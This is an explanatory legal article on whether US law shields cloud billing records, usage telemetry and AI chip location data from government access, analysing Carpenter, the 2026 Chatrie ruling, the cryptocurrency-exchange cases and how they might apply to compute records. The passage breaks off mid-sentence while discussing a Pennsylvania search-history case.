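# US legal protection of compute usage records from government access

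## What are compute usage records, and who holds them?

Compute usage records show who rented computing power, how much, when, on which hardware and where. Companies keep most of them for ordinary business reasons. A cloud provider, which rents computing power to customers over a network, needs them to bill for usage and detect machine failures. Under US law, whether a government agency may obtain these records depends on the kind of record, the company that holds it and the legal power the agency uses.

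The records fall into four kinds:

- Billing and account records give a customer's name, address, payment method, service type and charges, as the cloud provider holds them.
- Usage logs go further and show how many chips a customer ran, when, for how long and how heavily, without the customer's code or data.
- Chip location data show where a particular AI chip is or has been.
- A training-run report is a statement that a law requires a developer or cloud provider to file about the training of an AI model.

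The first three can exist without any government demand. The report exists only because a law calls for it.

All four differ from content, which is what the customer stores or processes: code, training data, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Cloud providers draw a similar distinction. Google's August 2023 cloud privacy notice groups account details, payments, settings and technical details of usage as "Service Data", which excludes the customer's own data. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that customers can have a good constitutional claim to privacy in encrypted content but a weaker one in usage metrics.

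### What each company records

An itemised cloud bill can hold much of what one would expect to find only in a usage log. According to *Line item details*, the guide to Amazon Web Services' billing reports, the reports list for each charge the account that incurred it, the start and end time, the amount of usage, the type of machine and the zone that hosted it. They also identify the individual machine if the customer asks for it.

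Besides billing data, providers collect telemetry, the stream of readings they take from the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveyed providers and found that billing data and readings for whole clusters (groups of linked machines) were standard, while only some providers collected readings from inside each machine, such as how busy each chip was. Two providers that specialise in AI now document such collection as routine. According to CoreWeave's *Hardware observability*, NVIDIA's chip-monitoring tool comes pre-installed on all servers and the customer has nothing to set up. CoreWeave's staff can see the results too, since its *More visibility, fewer issues* promises customers "the same visibility that we have". According to Crusoe's *CMK Telemetry*, the company collects chip, memory and network metrics every 60 seconds and keeps them for 30 days.

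Crusoe also collects container logs, the text that a customer's programs output as they run. A training program's logs may include file names, settings and error rates. These logs are closer to content than to metering data, and Crusoe keeps them in the same monitoring system as the temperature readings.

Chip makers can also hold usage records. In May 2026 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opened general access to Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data centre chips. A customer installs a small program on each machine that streams readings to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes graphs of utilisation, temperature and power for each machine, grouped by data centre, state or country. NVIDIA's *Settings* page gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. That is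 twelve times as long as Crusoe keeps its metrics, so NVIDIA may still have a record after the cloud provider has deleted its own.

The same service produces chip location data. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* mention location fields and inventory reports that NVIDIA signs digitally. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its messages to NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as an internet address locates a computer. That would usually be enough to identify the country but not the building. NVIDIA stresses that the service is optional and that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology. If a chip's owner never installs the program, NVIDIA would not receive this data, but it would still have its own sales records.

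The data centre operator is often the cloud provider. If the provider leases space, the landlord knows which halls each tenant occupies and how much power the tenant draws. The developer has the most complete information, because it knows what it was training and why. Some large developers own their data centres, so no outside cloud provider holds a second copy of their usage logs.

### A start-up's sixty days

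Suppose a fictional start-up rents 4,096 AI chips from a cloud provider for 60 days. The provider's bill adds up to:

4,096 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 5,898,240 chip-hours

To turn chip-hours into the size of a training run, an investigator needs two more numbers. One is the top speed of each chip, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single calculations that make up a run) per second. The other is utilisation, the share of that top speed that the start-up's software actually reached. Assume 10^15 FLOP per second and 40%:

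5,898,240 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is roughly a twelfth of the 10^26 FLOP at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

The bill lists the type of machine, so the investigator can look up the chip's top speed. It doesn't show utilisation, but the investigator can still calculate an upper limit on the computation. If every chip had run at top speed for all 60 days, the total would have been about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about a fifth of 10^26. An agency would need only the bill to tell whether the start-up had crossed that threshold on these chips.

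The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, applying stricter rules to models above 10^25 FLOP. The start-up would pass it at a utilisation of about 47%. The billing record alone can't show whether it did, but the usage log helps because it shows how hard the chips were working. Heim and colleagues call the estimate from rented hardware "theoretical" and the estimate from usage readings "empirical". They treat even the empirical estimate as an upper bound, since some of the operations may have been unrelated to the run.

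An agency might want to know what the chips were used for as well as how much they were used. The bill for those 5.9 million chip-hours would look the same whether they went to one large training run, dozens of small experiments, or two months of answering users' questions with a finished model. A usage log narrows the possibilities. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run in 2024 would keep its chips at a fairly constant load, pass data between machines in recognisable patterns and exchange little with the outside internet.

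Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used such patterns to tell ten kinds of model architecture apart with 95% accuracy. The classifiers were trained on readings from more than 3,000 computing jobs at MIT. This result blurs the distinction between usage and content, because the architecture is part of the customer's design and the classifiers identified it without seeing any code. The result may not carry over to a commercial cloud, since researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. A 5% error rate is also high if each error sends a false report to a regulator. Customers can also disguise a job, though doing so would probably slow it down.

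Neither the bill nor the metered readings would show what data the start-up trained on, what the model can do or what the start-up means to do with it. They also wouldn't show work done elsewhere, so if the start-up switched providers during the run, each provider would have records of only its own part. The name on the account may be false too. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of their identifying information but can hardly alter the billed hours.

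The records an agency can get also depend on when it asks. If the start-up's provider followed Crusoe's schedule, the readings from the first half of the run would be gone by day 60. An agency that asked the next week would find a complete bill but a usage log missing its first half.

### Why governments want the records

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is the input to AI that governments can most easily detect and measure, because a large training run needs thousands of physical chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, while code, data and trained models are easy to copy and hard to monitor. The possible uses they listed include mandatory reports from cloud providers and an international chip registry, and the risks include threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets.

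Heim and colleagues proposed a formal role for cloud providers as "record keepers". The records would show governments where AI development was heading, link large customers to their legal identities, and help investigators trace responsibility after an accident or a crime. Under the proposal, regulators could ask for high-level figures, but the detailed logs would stay with the provider unless enforcement or a court case required them.

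In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) gave a concrete example of the opposing worry when they asked whether the FBI should be able to take information gathered by an on-chip checking mechanism and put it in a national database of chip use, access and location. All three papers date from the first half of 2024, when the Biden order was in force. Its revocation in January 2025 removed one reason to collect the records. Other reasons remain, including export controls on chips and ordinary criminal investigations, where a cloud bill may show who paid for the machine used in a fraud.

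### How a government gets a record

An agency that wants the start-up's records has seven main routes, which differ in who must agree beforehand and what the government must show.

| Route | Who must agree first | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause: a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime |
| Court order on a lower showing | A judge | Less than probable cause, such as specific facts linking the records to a criminal investigation |
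| Grand jury subpoena | No judge; a prosecutor usually issues it for the grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides on criminal charges | Very little, unless the recipient objects; then, that the records could bear on the inquiry |
| Administrative subpoena | No judge; the agency issues it under a statute | Usually nothing at first; if the recipient resists, that the demand is within the agency's power and relevant |
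| Mandatory report | Nobody, once the rule is in force | Nothing about the particular customer |
| Voluntary hand-over | The company | Nothing, provided no law forbids the company to share |
| Purchase | The seller | Nothing, provided no law forbids the sale |

Protection drops sharply between the second row and the third, where a judge is no longer part of the process. A company that receives a subpoena can object in court, but the customer may never learn of the subpoena. In a report on the government requests it had received, Amazon (2016) said that subpoenas usually come without substantive review by a judge, and that it produced only non-content information in response to them. Compute usage records are mostly non-content, so under that policy a subpoena could have been enough to obtain the start-up's bill.

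Company promises fill some of the gap. AWS states on its security blog that Amazon discloses customer information only under a legally valid and binding order, which would rule out both voluntary disclosure and sale. It also promises, with exceptions, to notify customers before it discloses content, but as worded, this promise does not cover bills and usage logs. Legal limits matter more because a company can rewrite its policy.

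Those limits have two layers. The first is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under the test Lu describes, the government conducts a search when it violates a person's reasonable expectation of privacy, which means the person must actually expect privacy and that expectation must be reasonable. The amendment restrains only the government, so a cloud provider that reads its own meters to prepare a bill does not conduct a search in the constitutional sense. But if a law forced the provider to go through customers' files it would not otherwise open, a court might treat it as the government's agent, and the amendment would then apply.

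The Fourth Amendment applies only when the government conducts a search or seizure. For decades, obtaining business records has usually counted as neither because of the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person generally keeps no Fourth Amendment protection in information voluntarily given to someone else. The start-up gave the provider its name and card number, and its use of the chips generated the rest of the records.

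Statutes form the second layer of protection, after the Constitution. Congress can protect records that the Constitution does not. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data held by communications and computing services, does this for some customer records by setting the kind of legal process an agency must use to get them. But Congress cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids. If a court held that taking two months of minute-by-minute usage logs was a search that needed a warrant, the agency would need one even if a statute allowed it to use a subpoena. An agency must therefore satisfy both the Constitution and any statute that applies.

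## How did Carpenter and Chatrie change the rule on records held by companies?

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception to the third-party doctrine for records of where a person's phone has been. Five justices widened that exception in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Neither case was about computing power, and the Court left the doctrine in place for other business records. Whether the exception could cover a cloud provider's usage logs therefore depends on the reasons the Court gave.

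### Bank records and dialled numbers

The third-party doctrine comes from two cases in the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. The Court reasoned that he had taken the risk that the bank would pass the information on to the government.

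In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled on his landline. He had voluntarily shared them with the telephone company, so he had given up his Fourth Amendment right in them.

Both decisions depended on the customer having disclosed the information, and customers disclose something to nearly every company they deal with. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a broad reading of the doctrine would leave a potentially vast amount of digital information unprotected, because people share it with technology companies just by using their products.

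### Carpenter's exception

Timothy Carpenter was a suspect in a string of robberies of Radio Shack stores. Investigators got cell-site records from his wireless carriers, which show which antenna a phone connected to and when. Carriers keep these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks. The investigators had no warrant and used court orders under the Stored Communications Act, which require less than probable cause. One carrier turned over 127 days of records, and the order to the other covered seven days.

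The government argued that Carpenter had shared his location with the carriers just as Miller had shared his transactions with the bank. The Court disagreed on two grounds.

One reason was how much the records reveal. People take their phones almost everywhere, including into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, so a log of the phone's location reveals much of the owner's life. Police once had to choose a suspect first and then pay officers to follow them. Because cell-site records cover everyone and go back in time, police can now choose a suspect later and reconstruct their movements cheaply. The Court saw "a world of difference" between such records and the cheques and phone numbers in the older cases.

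The Court's other ground was that phone users don't, in any meaningful sense, volunteer a comprehensive record of their movements. A phone logs its location simply by operating, and the Court thought people could hardly take part in modern society without one.

The Court relied on both grounds together and did not say whether one would be enough. That matters for business records, which may reveal a great deal even though the customer freely chose to create them. The Court also called its decision narrow and did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. It held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

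### Two hours of data around a credit union

*Chatrie* raised that open question. On 20 May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Surveillance footage showed him approaching from a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. The police had no suspect, so they tried to identify him through the phone.

In Chatrie, the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. Google usually received these warrants because of its Location History service, which more than 500 million people had switched on. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016. The number rose to 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

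The Midlothian warrant set out three steps:

1. Google gave the police anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
2. The police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for those phones, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police narrowed the list again, and Google named three users.

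One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery. He asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that there had been no search. The full Fourth Circuit then split seven to seven on that point.

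The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning, so the reasoning has a bare majority of five votes.

The majority set Google's data beside the records in *Carpenter*:

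| | Cell-site records (*Carpenter*) | Location History (*Chatrie*) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | About 20 metres, sometimes with the floor of the building |
| Readings per day | 101 on average | About 720 |
| Period | Seven days from one carrier, 127 from the other | Two hours |
| What creates the record | The phone connects to the network | The user switches the service on, and it then runs constantly |
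| User's access | Most users don't know the records exist | Users can view and edit them |

Google's location data was much more precise than the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. A circle with a radius of 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres, and even the smallest sector in *Carpenter* was more than 250 times that size. But the police took far less data from Google. One reading every two minutes for two hours gives about 60 readings, while seven days of cell-site records at the average rate would give about 700.

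The majority reasoned that everything that had counted in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly in *Chatrie*. Kagan added that Location History is "more the individual's own", a consideration that had not helped Carpenter. People used it as a journal, for example to look up a restaurant they had visited two weeks earlier. Kagan compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as theirs even though Google stores them.

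### Why the short period did not matter

The government mainly argued that obtaining two hours of a person's movements reveals too little to count as a search. The majority answered that a single trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. Police could also pick out a political rally or a gun show and see who had attended.

Kagan then rejected any threshold because, once the Fourth Amendment covers a kind of information, it applies however little the government takes. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court's leading wiretap case, agents had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. A threshold would also be hard to apply. If the limit were six hours, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

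The government also weakened its case by conceding that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search. It argued that the concession didn't matter because Chatrie had not gone home. But officers can't know where someone went until they see the data, and the Court has long held that a search is lawful or unlawful from the moment it starts.

On this reasoning, the size of the database matters but the size of the request doesn't. Police could choose any two hours from a near-complete record of a person's movements, and the majority thought this freedom to choose made their power greater. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, an analysis of the ruling by the law firm WilmerHale, likewise concludes that protection depends on the nature of the information, not on the duration or comprehensiveness of a particular request.

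Some supporters of the result think the Court went too far here. Matthew Tokson, a legal scholar writing in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), agrees that duration shouldn't matter when police search records of the past, but thinks it should matter for live observation. An officer may photograph a house from the pavement, but a hidden camera that watches it for months is much more intrusive. If courts had to ignore duration, they might allow both.

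### The opt-in argument

The government's other argument relied on the third-party doctrine. A phone creates cell-site records automatically, but Chatrie had to switch Location History on. Only about a third of Google account holders had done so, and the government argued that this showed people did not need it.

The Supreme Court replied partly on the facts. Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. In the prompt, Google did not disclose how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that it might give the data to the government. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, pointed out that Google did advise users that it could use their location for advertising and share it with law enforcement. The Court and Alito therefore disagreed in part about whether a disclosure elsewhere is enough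 when the prompt is vague.

More broadly, the majority held that, regardless of Google's wording, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Kagan noted that nearly everything on a smartphone needs some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or uploading a photo, and people carry smartphones to use such services. A test based on popularity would require courts to decide what share of users makes a service unavoidable, and what happens when a popular feature becomes less popular. The government's lawyer had suggested that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders had enabled the service.

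That leaves open cases in which a customer does share information in the full sense. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists this as unresolved, along with what kind of consent would be enough. A business that negotiates a cloud contract has usually had more chance to read the terms than someone setting up a phone.

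### Gorsuch's property approach

Gorsuch would have dropped the reasonable-expectation test from *Katz*, and the third-party doctrine with it. He would ask whether the government searched any of the "persons, houses, papers, and effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. In the eighteenth century "effects" meant most kinds of personal property, so the answer depends on whether Location History belonged to Chatrie.

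Gorsuch thought the data belonged to Chatrie, who held most of the rights that make up ownership. Google's agreement called the data "your" information. Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access, which resembles an owner's right to exclude others. Virginia's computer crime law defines computer data as property, and more than half the states have similar laws. Gorsuch didn't think Google owned the data just because it held it, any more than a valet owns a car after taking the keys. In his view, the government therefore searched Chatrie's property when it made Google look through the data on its behalf, and again when officers examined the results.

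No other justice joined this opinion. Jim Harper, who had filed a brief in the case, complained in *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie* (2026) that justices who could have improved Fourth Amendment law had not done so. But Gorsuch saw some of the approach in the majority's wording, since something a user reasonably understands "as his own" sounds a lot like property. Kagan replied that property law often shapes what people expect to be private, and that the two approaches will sometimes lead to the same result.

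The property approach is hard to apply because courts have decided little about who owns the data a company compiles about its customers. Tokson found no authority settling whether Location History was Chatrie's property. The approach also depends heavily on the contract. A customer who can edit and delete a record has a much better claim to it than one who can only view it. Cloud customers generally can't edit their bills, so their claim to those records is weaker.

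### The case for the older rule

Alito's dissent makes two arguments against Chatrie's claim, and they drew different support. The more radical one is that a demand for documents is not a search. According to Alito, until the late nineteenth century the ban on unreasonable searches protected only the physical security of people and their property, and it did not cover orders to produce documents. He gives the example of a travel agency that contracts with a customer to keep a detailed chronicle of the customer's road trips. If a grand jury subpoenaed the chronicle, he argues, the customer would have had no ground to object under the original understanding of the ban.

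Alito added that Google had given the police a spreadsheet of facts, not the files. Even if Chatrie owned the files, Alito argued, he did not own the fact that he was at the credit union at a certain time. On this view, a customer would almost never have a Fourth Amendment claim against a subpoena to a company. The majority answered that the Court had already rejected the argument in *Carpenter*, and no other justice joined this part of the dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas had made a similar historical argument when dissenting in *Carpenter*, but in *Chatrie* he joined only the part of Alito's dissent arguing that the Court should not have decided the case.

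Alito's more moderate argument, which Justice Amy Coney Barrett supported, accepted the reasonable-expectation test. Alito argued that *Miller* should control because Google, like the bank in that case, was a party to a bargain rather than a neutral custodian of Chatrie's papers. Google provided a service in return for data that it used to sell advertising. In Alito's view, *Carpenter* did not change this, because Chatrie's records covered less time, centred on a public place and came from a service Chatrie had chosen. Barrett also wrote separately to say she did not object to *Carpenter* itself.

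Writing alone again, Alito asked why phone location deserves protection when bank records do not. Payment cards are arguably as indispensable as phones, and a card statement can show political donations, religious gifts and visits to a psychiatrist. Gorsuch, coming from the opposite side, asked why bank records count as "truly shared" if Location History does not.

The majority had no full answer. It repeated that location records reveal far more than the records in *Miller* and *Smith*, but that is harder to say of a modern card history than it was of paper cheques in 1976. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, which welcomes the decision, concedes that the Court has never fully explained the difference. Until it does, lawyers can only argue that a new kind of record is more like a bank statement or more like a location log.

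### How much of the doctrine is left?

Commentators disagree sharply about how far the ruling reaches. Tokson considers the third-party doctrine "on life support", confined to a few old cases that the Court keeps mainly out of respect for precedent. On this reading, people who take part in a common activity do not voluntarily expose their information, even if they could in theory have avoided it. That would protect a vast amount of internet use.

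Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar writing on TeachPrivacy (2026), thinks the Court is narrowing the doctrine but not ending it. He finds three limits in the opinion. The doctrine may not apply to an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, and it probably doesn't apply where sharing data is an indispensable part of daily life or where people regard the data as their own. If each limit were enough on its own, much of the data that companies hold would fall outside the doctrine. Solove notes that the indispensability limit is hard to reconcile with *Miller* and *Smith*, because bank accounts and telephones were already indispensable when the Court decided those cases.

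Just Security takes the opposite view and calls the decision "narrow and incremental". The Court removed the seven-day question from *Carpenter* and extended protection from one kind of phone location record to another. Its stated holding covers only location information. WilmerHale takes a middle position, that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but cover less and less of modern technology. Even Alito, who feared that the ruling would spread, accepted that Amazon purchase histories and Venmo payment logs still fall "squarely within" the doctrine.

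Stanford law professor Orin Kerr backed the government before the ruling in the *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), arguing that there was probably no search because Chatrie had opted in, but that the Court should not rely on the short period. The majority agreed about the period but rejected the opt-in argument. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr later called the opinion "surprising" and expansive, and said people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

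The narrow reading is the safer guide to what binds lower courts today, because the Court did not overrule any earlier case and described its holding in terms of location. The broader readings are predictions, though the majority's reasoning supports them, most strongly for personal data on smartphones. That support is weaker for a company that rents thousands of chips, because the majority relied heavily on the role of phones in daily life.

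### Winning the point and losing the case

A police search can still be lawful, since a valid warrant normally makes a search reasonable in a criminal investigation. The Court also did not rule out searches without a warrant in emergencies. It sent Chatrie's case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step of the warrant rested on probable cause and described the search precisely enough.

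Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have decided that question immediately and held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant let officers choose whose data to examine further without returning to the judge. The officers first asked for the additional data on all 19 phones and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted.

Chatrie has also objected that Google had to search the accounts of all its Location History users to find the phones inside the circle, which he compared to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain contraband. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. The Supreme Court did not say whether the Fifth Circuit was right. The answer could affect any demand that a company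 search all its customers' records for a match, including a demand that a cloud provider name everyone who rented more than a certain number of chips.

Mealey's reported in October 2026 that the Fourth Circuit had set the case for argument (*4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*). A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

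Even if the warrant fails, Chatrie will probably stay convicted. Courts normally exclude evidence that the government obtained through an unconstitutional search, but in *United States v. Leon* (1984) the Supreme Court created a good-faith exception for officers who reasonably relied on a warrant. A defendant can defeat it by showing one of four things:

- The officer's sworn statement was knowingly or recklessly false.
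- The judge merely rubber-stamped the application.
- The sworn statement contained almost no supporting facts.
- The warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it.

NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply to Chatrie. Carpenter lost under the same exception after winning in the Supreme Court, and his 116-year sentence stood. The investigators in his case had only a court order, so the exception can allow courts to admit evidence even when there was no warrant.

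This weakens the position of the first defendant to challenge the seizure of any new kind of record. If a court held for the first time that usage logs need a warrant, prosecutors could argue that the officers had reasonably followed the law as it stood. That would be harder to argue in later cases. Alito saw this as a reason not to hear *Chatrie* at all, because the ruling was unlikely to help the defendant. The majority replied that courts may settle the constitutional question first to guide the police.

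Lower courts may also read *Chatrie* narrowly, as they often have with *Carpenter*. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts have generally refused to extend *Carpenter* to databases of licence plate readings. Some courts have read *Carpenter* more broadly. The full Fourth Circuit, for example, held that Baltimore needed a warrant for aerial surveillance that recorded much of the city for 12 hours a day.

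Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, expects judges to gradually narrow the new protection. They will usually face the question when a defendant asks to exclude evidence, after the search has already turned up something incriminating. They won't see the many people whose data the police examined without finding anything. Lopez notes that Google objected to 3,000 geofence warrants as too broad after judges had signed them, and that the police did not pursue 2,500 of those. Solove also doubts how much a warrant protects, citing a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of applications and took a median of three minutes to review them.

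## Does the Fourth Amendment protect cloud billing and usage logs?

No court is known to have decided whether a cloud customer has Fourth Amendment rights in billing records or usage logs. Lu wrote in 2025 that courts had not addressed the question even for the data that customers store in the cloud. The closest decisions concern internet addresses, search histories and accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. Most favour the government, but all came before *Chatrie*, which rejected part of their reasoning.

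The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect billing records. Usage logs are harder to judge, because the term covers anything from total chip-hours to a reading from every chip every minute. For either, a court would probably ask how much the record reveals and whether the customer truly shared it.

### Billing records

A cloud bill is much like the bank records in *Miller*. The customer gives its name, address and card number because the provider needs them to collect payment, and the provider calculates the charge from its own meters. The Supreme Court majority in *Chatrie* described sharing, in the normal sense, as wanting a third party to see or use the information. The customer wants the provider to use its card number and, if it disputes a charge, to look at the hours billed.

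A cloud bill is a record of a purchase, like the Amazon histories that Alito placed within the third-party doctrine. It reveals enough to put an upper limit on the size of a training run, which a competitor would like to know. But *Miller* leaves even a revealing bank statement unprotected, so a court would need an unusual reason to give a list of rented machines more protection.

Itemised bills are more difficult because they may contain much of the information in a usage log. If a court protected usage logs, it would probably have to protect the itemised lines of the bill too, because agencies could otherwise get that information by asking for the bill.

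### The cryptocurrency cases

Of the businesses federal appeals courts have ruled on, cryptocurrency exchanges are the most similar to cloud providers, because they hold customers' names, payment details and a dated log of each customer's activity.

In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), the Fifth Circuit rejected a defendant's argument that *Carpenter* protected the records of his Bitcoin transactions, both at Coinbase, an American exchange, and on the blockchain, the public ledger of all Bitcoin transactions. As Jones Day's *No Search Warrant Required for Records of Bitcoin Transactions* (2020) explains, agents could subpoena the exchange's records without a warrant. The court thought Coinbase's records were limited compared with a phone's location history, and noted that a customer has to act to make a transaction, while a phone reveals its location just by being on.

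A later case involved far more customers. In 2016 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) served Coinbase with a "John Doe" summons, a demand for records about taxpayers whose names the agency doesn't know. The IRS first asked about every US customer who had traded between 2013 and 2015, then narrowed the request to customers with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a year, which still covered 14,355 accounts. Coinbase fought the summons in court for about a year before handing over part of the data, according to Accounting Today's *SCOTUS rebuffs bid to protect Coinbase user data from IRS*. The judge had allowed the IRS to obtain names, transaction logs and account statements, but not customers' correspondence.

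One of those customers, James Harper, received an IRS letter in 2019 suggesting that he might not have reported his transactions properly. Harper maintained that he had, and sued to make the agency return or destroy the records. In *James Harper v. Daniel I. Werfel* (2024), Judge Lipez wrote for the First Circuit that Harper had no Fourth Amendment claim. The court considered the transaction logs directly analogous to the cheques and deposit slips in *Miller*, and found that even several years of them gave a much less detailed picture of a person's daily life than location records. It also reasoned that customers opted in to each transaction and that nobody needed an exchange to take part in modern society. Harper could have traded directly with other Bitcoin users, which is more private but takes more technical skill.

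Lipez conceded that a small record can expose a much larger one, which matters for computing. Once the government connects a name to a Bitcoin address, it can read all the trades made from that address on the public ledger. The court held that this made no difference because the larger record was also financial.

On 30 June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Harper's appeal in *Harper v. Faulkender*, previously called *Harper v. O'Donnell* and renamed as the head of the IRS changed. CryptoSlate's headline *Supreme Court confirms IRS right to access customer data from crypto exchanges* overstates the result, because a refusal to hear a case leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

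The comparison with cloud records is unfavorable to the start-up. Like Coinbase's log, the record of its chip-hours gives an account, a time and an amount, and the company that holds the record was a party to every transaction. An agency could also copy the John Doe method and ask for the records of all customers above some number of chip-hours. Harper objected to such a broad request, but Lipez answered that one customer's expectation of privacy doesn't grow because the government also asks about thousands of others.

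*Chatrie* weakens some of this reasoning. The Supreme Court majority gave little weight to the fact that a phone user had opted in to a service, and it treated the fact that phone tracking "runs against everyone" as a point against the government. The majority did not disturb the First Circuit's other reason, that financial records reveal much less than location records. A lower court could still reach the same result for an exchange on that reason alone.

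### How much does a usage log reveal?

A usage log can be very large. If the start-up's provider took a reading every 60 seconds, as Crusoe does, it would collect 86,400 readings of each metric per chip in 60 days, or about 354 million across the cluster. Google's Location History would have recorded about 43,200 positions for one phone over the same period.

The number of readings is a poor measure of the privacy at stake, though. A large training run keeps its chips at a fairly constant load, so most of those 354 million readings would be nearly identical. The rest would show when the run began, how often it crashed and whether the start-up had moved from small experiments to one large model. Someone who followed the readings for a few months could make a good guess at the start-up's research plans and next release date.

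The classifiers that Heim and colleagues describe, which recognised a model's architecture from hardware readings alone, strengthen the case for protection. If the technique worked reliably on a commercial cloud, an agency could learn part of a customer's design without asking for code. A lawyer for the start-up could then cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house, even though the imager detected only heat and was unlikely to show anything intimate. But as Lu notes, *Kyllo* depended mainly on the special protection of the home, and a rented data centre is not a home. The police in *Kyllo* also took the readings themselves, whereas a cloud provider takes readings of its own machines.

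The larger difficulty is the type of information. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned records of people's movements. A company's compute usage log covers chips that stay in a data center, and it reveals little about anyone's health, family or beliefs.

*Chatrie* also rules out an exception for small requests, so a judge who protected two months of minute-by-minute readings would find it hard to let an agency get ten minutes of them with a subpoena. Some judges may therefore prefer to leave all usage logs unprotected. Others may treat totals and detailed readings as different kinds of information, as courts already distinguish the outside of a letter from its contents.

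### Did the customer share it?

Courts have mostly held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the data that internet use generates. Lu reports that several federal appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, because the address conveys nothing of substance. Courts have treated the "to" and "from" lines of an email similarly. In *United States v. Soybel* (2021), the Seventh Circuit added that a user has to do something to generate IP data, whereas a phone reveals its location without the user doing anything.

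These decisions are less secure after *Chatrie*. Location History drew partly on IP addresses, so an address can help reveal something substantive when a company combines it with other signals. The majority also refused to distinguish carrying a phone from using it. But the holding in *Chatrie* covers only phone location, so the rule for an IP address alone has probably survived.

The government has a harder case to make for search histories, because people type their thoughts into a search box. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered such records in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, decided in December 2025. Police were looking for the person who had sexually assaulted a woman the court called K.M. They suspected that the attacker had looked up her name or address beforehand, so they used a reverse keyword warrant, which is a warrant for a search company's records of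 who searched for particular words. Kurtz argued that the warrant was invalid, so the court first had to consider whether he had any right to privacy in his searches.

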